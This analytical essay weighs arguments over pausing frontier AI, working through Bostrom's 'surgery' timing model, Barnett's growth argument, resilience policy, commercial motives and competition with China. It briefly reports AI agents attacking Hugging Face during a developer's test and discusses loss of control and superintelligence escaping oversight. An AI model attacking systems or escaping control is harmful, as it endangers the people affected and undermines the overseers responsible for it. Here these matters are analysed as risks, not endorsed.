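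The July attack should teach a sceptic who was confident that AI systems would never do such a thing much more than one who always expected accidents on the way to safe AI. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 1 per cent, and thinks an attack like this would be 90 per cent likely if a catastrophe were coming and 50 per cent likely if it were not. The attack should then raise his estimate only to about 1.8 per cent. If he had thought such an attack only 10 per cent likely without a coming catastrophe, his estimate should rise to about 8 per cent.

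### Making one exception

Many people who want to slow AI say that they favour technology in general and are making one exception. This is a good answer to the charge that they are hostile to technology as such, if they would make the same exception for anything equally dangerous. A biologist who welcomes engineered crops but would ban both mirror bacteria and superintelligence applies the same rule to all three. ITIF also makes an exception for nuclear power.

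Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, argues that this answer will become less credible. In simple economic models, growth could become about ten times as fast if AI can replace human workers. AI would then be the source of most new technology, so halting it would amount to halting technology. He compares this to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most of the inventions that followed.

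The strength of this argument depends on how long the halt lasts. Suppose the economy starts at 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year without such AI, or by 20 per cent with it. The table shows its size after ten years in each case.

| Policy | Size after ten years |
|---|---|
| No pause | 619 |
| Pause of six months | 571 |
| Pause of one year | 526 |
| Permanent ban | 122 |

A one-year pause leaves the economy 15 per cent smaller in the tenth year than with no pause, but still more than four times as large as under a ban. Barnett's argument is therefore strong against a permanent ban but much weaker against a pause, unless the pause is likely to become permanent, as temporary restrictions sometimes do.

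The table also treats AI as a single thing that a government must either stop or allow. None of the main proposals would take away the models people already use, except perhaps a very strict version of the worldwide ban. According to TechRadar, Amodei said at the September conference that if development froze now, people would be getting only 5 to 10 per cent of the value existing AI could provide. His company sells AI and the figure is a guess, but if it is roughly right, a pause in frontier development would leave plenty of room for growth.

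Besides fast growth, Barnett has to assume that people will stay in control of the AI that produces it, or that losing control would be bearable. It is hard to be confident that people will stay in control while believing that AI will be able to do almost all human work, because a system capable of running the economy would be much harder to stop.

Barnett partly relies on the second. He expects people and AI systems to live together peacefully and agrees that human extinction would be a tragedy, but he thinks it would not destroy everything of value, since AI systems would have lives and relationships of their own. He compares people today to hunter-gatherers, whose world ended when others took up farming, and thinks most of us are glad it did. But the first farmers expected to feed their children, and many hunter-gatherers never chose the change and lost their land to people who had. Nobody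 knows whether AI systems experience anything, and a reader who doubts that they do can accept everything Barnett says about growth and still prefer slower growth.

People who make an exception for AI must also defend the assumptions that it poses a greater kind of danger than earlier technologies did and that a limit can stop dangerous systems while sparing most useful ones. If the same models turn out to create both the danger and nearly all of the growth, the exception is no longer small. Its supporters would then have to say openly that they would give up most technical progress for a time to reduce the chance that everyone dies. Some would say so, and whether the trade is good depends on how large that chance is.

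### Resilience instead of restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to restricting AI for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They think nobody can give a meaningful probability for an AI catastrophe, so governments should choose policies that work tolerably well whoever turns out to be right about AI.

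They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, a government can repair vulnerable software and require companies to report incidents. Both measures are useful whether the attacker is an AI agent or a person. By contrast, if AI is an ordinary technology, restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies reduces competition and concentrates power for no benefit. It could also make society more fragile, because a flaw in one of a few dominant systems would affect almost everyone.

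This is a serious objection to a permanent ban or a strict licensing system, and it avoids the weakness of the hoax theory because it doesn't require anyone to be sure the danger is unreal. But resilience works only if people survive the first failure and can learn from it. Wildavsky's defence of trial and error had the same limit, and a superintelligence that escaped control is about the clearest case where trial and error wouldn't work.

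Slow adoption also doesn't protect against accidents that happen before anyone adopts the technology. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a developer's test, not serving customers. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If that continues, a developer could have a far more dangerous system long before most offices have learned to use the current one.

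Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attack did little damage, as a failure should in a resilient society. That is fair for July 2026, but a stronger swarm might do more damage, and slower progress would give people the time they need to prepare for it. Several of Amodei's proposals, such as compulsory incident reports and evaluators inside the companies, would serve resilience as well as they serve pacing. The real disagreement between the two sides is over whether the law should ever stop a company from training a model.

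### The suspicion of commercial motives

Some critics think the AI companies warn of disaster because it is good for business. In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) reports that Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which drew new attention to the risks. According to Alberto, others read Amodei's September essay as marketing for Anthropic's public share sale. The sale raised $81 billion on 19 November, and the share price rose 15.9 per cent when Amodei announced the training delay eleven days later.

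The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company much, but it doesn't show why Amodei announced the delay. A leading company can profit from rules that burden smaller rivals, but he says that the law should apply mainly to developers of the most advanced models, including his own company. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to criticize their business sense, but their call for such regulation is also a reason to doubt that they are acting only for profit.

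This suspicion is hard to reconcile with the charge of Luddism, because someone who exaggerates how powerful his product is so that he can charge more for it does not oppose machines. It also applies to both sides, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. The handloom weavers showed that a claim can be true even when the people making it have an interest in it. Häggström has no AI company to promote, and he wants much stricter limits than Amodei does.

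Commercial motives matter more for deciding who should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to leaving the industry to regulate itself while Anthropic is winning that race. Amodei accepts part of this objection, since his proposals include a law. Outsiders would still need a way to check whether companies obey it, and Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

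### Competition with China

Trump argues that regulating AI would help China, and Huang told Congress that America must win the global competition. This argument does not depend on calling anyone a Luddite. A person could wish that nobody had invented AI and still want the United States to stay ahead, because a halt in one country would not stop the others.

This is another risk-risk trade-off, which Amodei accepts. One of his reasons for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would combine pacing with limits on China's access to advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft.

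Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-month pause in the United States alone could therefore use up half or all of that lead, while Anthropic's six-week delay uses between an eighth and a quarter. This is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but it assumes that being first is valuable. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and the same competition becomes a reason for an agreement. Altman similarly said that competitive pressure on America does not justify recklessness.

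Such an agreement will be hard to reach. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for chip restrictions makes that easy to believe in Beijing. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but each would also need a way to check that the other was keeping to a speed limit, and Amodei doubts how far that is possible.

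## Bostrom's surgery argument: deaths today against the risk from superintelligence

Nick Bostrom now argues, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that for people alive today the benefits of superintelligence might justify a serious chance of killing everyone. Many people who want to slow AI think no benefit could justify that. Bostrom co-invented the reversal test, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He starts from the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could perhaps prevent most of those deaths.

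Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, while some writers compare it to Russian roulette, in which a player risks his life for nothing. A patient with severe coronary disease is unlikely to die on any particular day, but without an operation he will probably die within months. The operation could kill him at once or give him many more years. He may be wise to accept a high risk, but also to postpone the operation if a better surgeon is on the way.

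Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He defers the impersonal analysis, which would also count people who may exist later. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation or whether digital minds have moral status. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### The highest risk worth taking

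Suppose people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence, and that a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07 per cent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If that rate never rose, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

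(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success would extend the remaining 40 years only to 60, *x* must be below one third.

The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch and *m*₁ the chance after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then worthwhile, on this measure, if

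*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life after the launch would be twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent with 1,400 years, and from 33 to 67 per cent with 60 years.

A reader on LessWrong, the online forum where Bostrom posted the paper, pointed out that by the same arithmetic it would be worth killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would approve of that. Bostrom answered that he had not called a 97 per cent risk acceptable, and that his simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, leaving out fairness and much else. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the expected results are the same. His reply is reasonable, but it means that nobody should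 quote the 97 per cent as the risk that people ought to take.

### When to stop waiting

People don't have to choose between launching now and never launching. They can wait while researchers make the technology safer, although some of them will die in the meantime. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is currently *p* and falls at a rate *k*, so that one more year of waiting lowers it by about *k* × *p*. During that year a fraction *m*₀ of the population dies, and each of those people would have had a chance of 1 − *p* of surviving a launch. Waiting also guarantees everyone else a year of ordinary life before the gamble. Compared with the centuries at stake, that year is worth only *m*₁. The gain from waiting therefore equals the loss when

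*k* × *p* + *m*₁ = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the risk at which people should stop waiting and launch:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *k*)

With 40 years of remaining life, *m*₀ is 0.025, and with 1,400 years it is about 0.0007. If *k* is 0.1, the formula gives about 19 per cent. A risk that started at 50 per cent would fall to that level after about nine and a half years.

Bostrom measures safety progress by the percentage the risk falls each year, rather than by *k*. A fall of 10 per cent a year corresponds to a *k* of about 0.105, so the launch comes after 9.4 years, when the risk is 18.6 per cent, which matches his table. The table below gives more results from his formula.

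| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, but the 14.3 appears to be a slip, because his formula reproduces the neighbouring figures.

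Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, waiting a year lowers it by only half a percentage point, while 2.5 per cent of people die. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, nearly all the improvement comes in the first two years, so waiting longer gains little. Intermediate rates of progress justify the longest waits, but from a starting risk of 50 per cent, no steady rate justifies waiting as long as ten years.

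That conclusion depends heavily on the death rate. About 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population each year. Bostrom's model uses 2.5 per cent because it gives everyone the same constant chance of dying, whereas most people face a low risk now and a high one in old age. If we put 0.75 per cent into the formula and still assume that the risk from superintelligence falls by a tenth each year, people should wait until that risk is 6 per cent, which takes about 20 years from a starting risk of 50 per cent. Today's population would age during the wait and die at a higher rate, so the best wait is probably between 9 and 20 years.

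The difference is even larger for the young. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. If she cares only about how long she lives, she loses nothing by waiting another year, and she should keep waiting until her risk of death begins to rise. The surgery comparison fits an 85-year-old man much better, because he may not live another year.

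### Impatience, better lives and the worst off

In the basic model, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Many people care less about distant years, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 97 to 44 per cent. The case for taking extreme risks therefore depends mostly on counting far-off centuries at full value.

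The next table shows how other assumptions change how long it is best to wait. In every row, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years |
| The same, but extra years count for less in a long life | 8.4 years |
| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good | 4.1 years |

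The fourth row allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He takes the strength of this aversion from health economics studies that asked people about lives of ordinary length. Nobody knows how well their answers apply to a gamble between death and several centuries of life.

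Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off, as many theories of justice require. This favours an earlier launch, because someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success, and may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch.

Bostrom discusses a view that points the other way, which some people hold, that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. On this view, the young have the most to lose from an early catastrophe because they have not had their 70 years. Bostrom thinks this confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people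 value their lives, but it doesn't show that a 70-year-old has as strong a claim to another 50 years as a child has.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

Researchers may learn much more about safety once they can study the dangerous system itself. Bostrom therefore divides the wait before launch into the time until someone can build a capable enough general AI and a deliberate pause after that. In one scenario, the system already exists, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about three and a half months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that.

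With a starting risk of either 20 or 50 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ends when the yearly rate drops from 25 to 5 per cent, and cuts the risk roughly in half. If the risk started at 50 per cent, people would therefore launch with about a 26 per cent chance that everyone would die. If the system is five years away and people can also choose how fast to develop it, the best plan in many of the scenarios is what Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building it as soon as possible and then pausing.

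Bostrom invented the rates of progress to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them. Amodei also thinks that time is worth more when researchers have powerful models to study, but he wants companies to slow down earlier than Bostrom suggests.

Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 20 per cent of the time, so one test can't reliably distinguish it from a system with a 10 per cent chance. Repeated tests help because people can launch sooner after a series of passes and wait longer after failures. In the scenario where the system is five years away and safety improves by 5 per cent a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. But testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

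A company that has just built the most powerful system in the world might not be willing to leave it unused while its rivals catch up. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He concedes that leads are now only a few months long. That may be enough for his shortest pauses, but not for a pause of 1.3 years unless the rivals also agree to stop.

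Bostrom lists many ways other pauses could go wrong. Governments might exempt military projects, or some countries might cheat. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast when it ends. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to accept a later one, and a temporary pause could become permanent. These are real dangers, and the recombinant DNA case showed how hard it can be to revise a precaution. But if developers race to build a superintelligence because they plan to pause at the end, and then do not pause, they will have taken the larger risk without the safety work that was supposed to justify it.

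### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's best-known earlier argument, in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), pointed in nearly the opposite direction. People might one day settle other galaxies. Each year of delay would waste resources that could have supported an enormous number of lives, but extinction would lose all the lives those galaxies could support over billions of years. He calculated that, for someone who wants the greatest total well-being, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He also observed that someone who counts only existing people has much more reason to hurry, an idea the 2026 paper develops.

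On an impersonal view, ordinary deaths during the wait matter much less, because new generations replace the people who die. The main cost of waiting is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered virus, destroys humanity first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares these two dangers. If *h* is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and a successful launch would end that danger, the best time to launch is when

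*p* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *k*)

Suppose *h* is 0.1 per cent and the risk from AI again starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. People should then launch after about 38 years, when the risk is slightly below 1 per cent. If *h* is 1 per cent, they should launch after 17 years, when the risk is about 9 per cent. An impersonal view therefore doesn't always require a very long delay. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish people should accept even larger ones.

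In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that people should hurry, and the modest one is that they should hurry if they accept a view that Bostrom himself need not hold. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish now and which to put off, since there may be no later chance to publish it.

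In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could form part of a more complex view. Philosophers often work out the implications of a theory they do not fully accept, and Bostrom had spent years doing so for the impersonal view. Still, the paper concludes without qualification that the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence is surgery. A reader could easily forget that the analogy holds, at best, only for people who are already alive.

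Another LessWrong reader suggested assuming that living people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, this reduces life expectancy from about 910 years to 820, but lets people wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4 and launch at a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 19. Around the best launch date, a long extra delay reduces living people's life expectancy fairly little and makes extinction much less likely. So even someone who cares mainly about existing people may have good reason to wait much longer than the delays in Bostrom's tables.

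### What living people want

Besides a long and pleasant life, existing people also want their children to be happy and humanity to continue. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they prefer an earlier one for hers. As Häggström points out, this covers only relatives who are already alive. It leaves out a woman's hope that her daughter will have children.

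People on LessWrong disagreed about how strong such wishes are. One critic pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and store nuclear waste to stay safe for centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on such things, and often leave debts to later generations. The critic replied that he did not claim people care equally about future generations, only that they are far from indifferent to human extinction, which is enough for the calculation above.

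Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept risks nearly as large as those in Bostrom's tables. He suspects that if someone offered them a life of 1,000 years in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030, they would find the offer absurd. Nobody has shown that he is right, and people often answer strange questions about probability badly. But an analyst who ignores what people say they want needs strong evidence that they are mistaken.

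A heart patient also decides for himself whether to have the operation, whereas launching a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including healthy people who had refused it. Häggström wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. When another critic raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that analysing the trade-offs can inform a decision without settling who should make it. That is true, but the comparison with surgery makes the risk sound more acceptable partly because patients normally consent.

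A vote would not fully solve the problem, because a majority can't consent on behalf of a minority. Many people who die during a long ban would never have agreed to it, and whatever governments decide, some people will bear a risk they rejected. But a vote would at least prevent a few executives from choosing for everyone else, and it would give them a reason to explain the risk honestly.

### Whether superintelligence would add centuries to life

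The extra centuries are as speculative as the catastrophe. Even a controllable superintelligence might fail to find a treatment for ageing. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10 per cent chance of leading to 1,400 years of life, and people otherwise live their remaining 40 years. A successful launch then gives them 176 years on average, and the highest acceptable risk in the simple model is still 77 per cent. With a 3 per cent discount rate, it is only about 7 per cent. Without discounting, the promised benefit is so large that it outweighs almost any doubt about whether it will arrive. Taleb and his co-authors reasoned in much the same way about harm when they argued that possible ruin outweighs any ordinary benefit.

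The treatment might also reach only some people. If it went to one person in ten, the average would again be 176 years, but the other nine would have taken the risk without benefiting. Others on LessWrong worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to rule everyone else for ever. Bostrom's main calculation leaves these outcomes out. He does mention that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which favours launching. A fair estimate would have to include both this possibility and the outcomes worse than death.

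Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, which would strengthen the case for waiting. In the formula, the highest risk at which people should launch approaches zero as *m*₀ approaches *m*₁. Bostrom gives the example of learning that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years to launch might then make sense, because most people alive now could expect to live that long.

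One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he admits that it could change the answer dramatically. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing had been slow but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. This would be another reason to pause late rather than early. It is also a reason to spend more on ageing research and specialized medical AI, whatever one thinks of superintelligence. If that work succeeds, old people will have less reason to accept the risks of a dangerous launch.

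### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2024) asked how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as the gain in consumption outweighs the risk of extinction, which it does until people value a year of life at more than ten times their annual consumption.

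Jones takes the current figure to be about six times. It rises as people grow richer, because another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while their lives get better and so they have more to lose by dying. How quickly it rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. On the common assumption that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the figure reaches ten after 40 years. By then people are about 55 times richer, and the total chance of extinction has been about 33 per cent. If the benefit shrinks somewhat faster, so that well-being can never rise above a fixed ceiling, they should stop after only four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent.

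Jones's results are more cautious than Bostrom's mainly because wealth and longer life are different kinds of benefit. A person who is already comfortable has little reason to risk death for more money, but she may have good reason to risk it for a cure if she is dying. As Bostrom notes, Jones also finds that people should accept a much larger total risk if AI reduces mortality. The case for taking a large risk with AI therefore depends much more on what it could do for medicine than on how rich it could make us.
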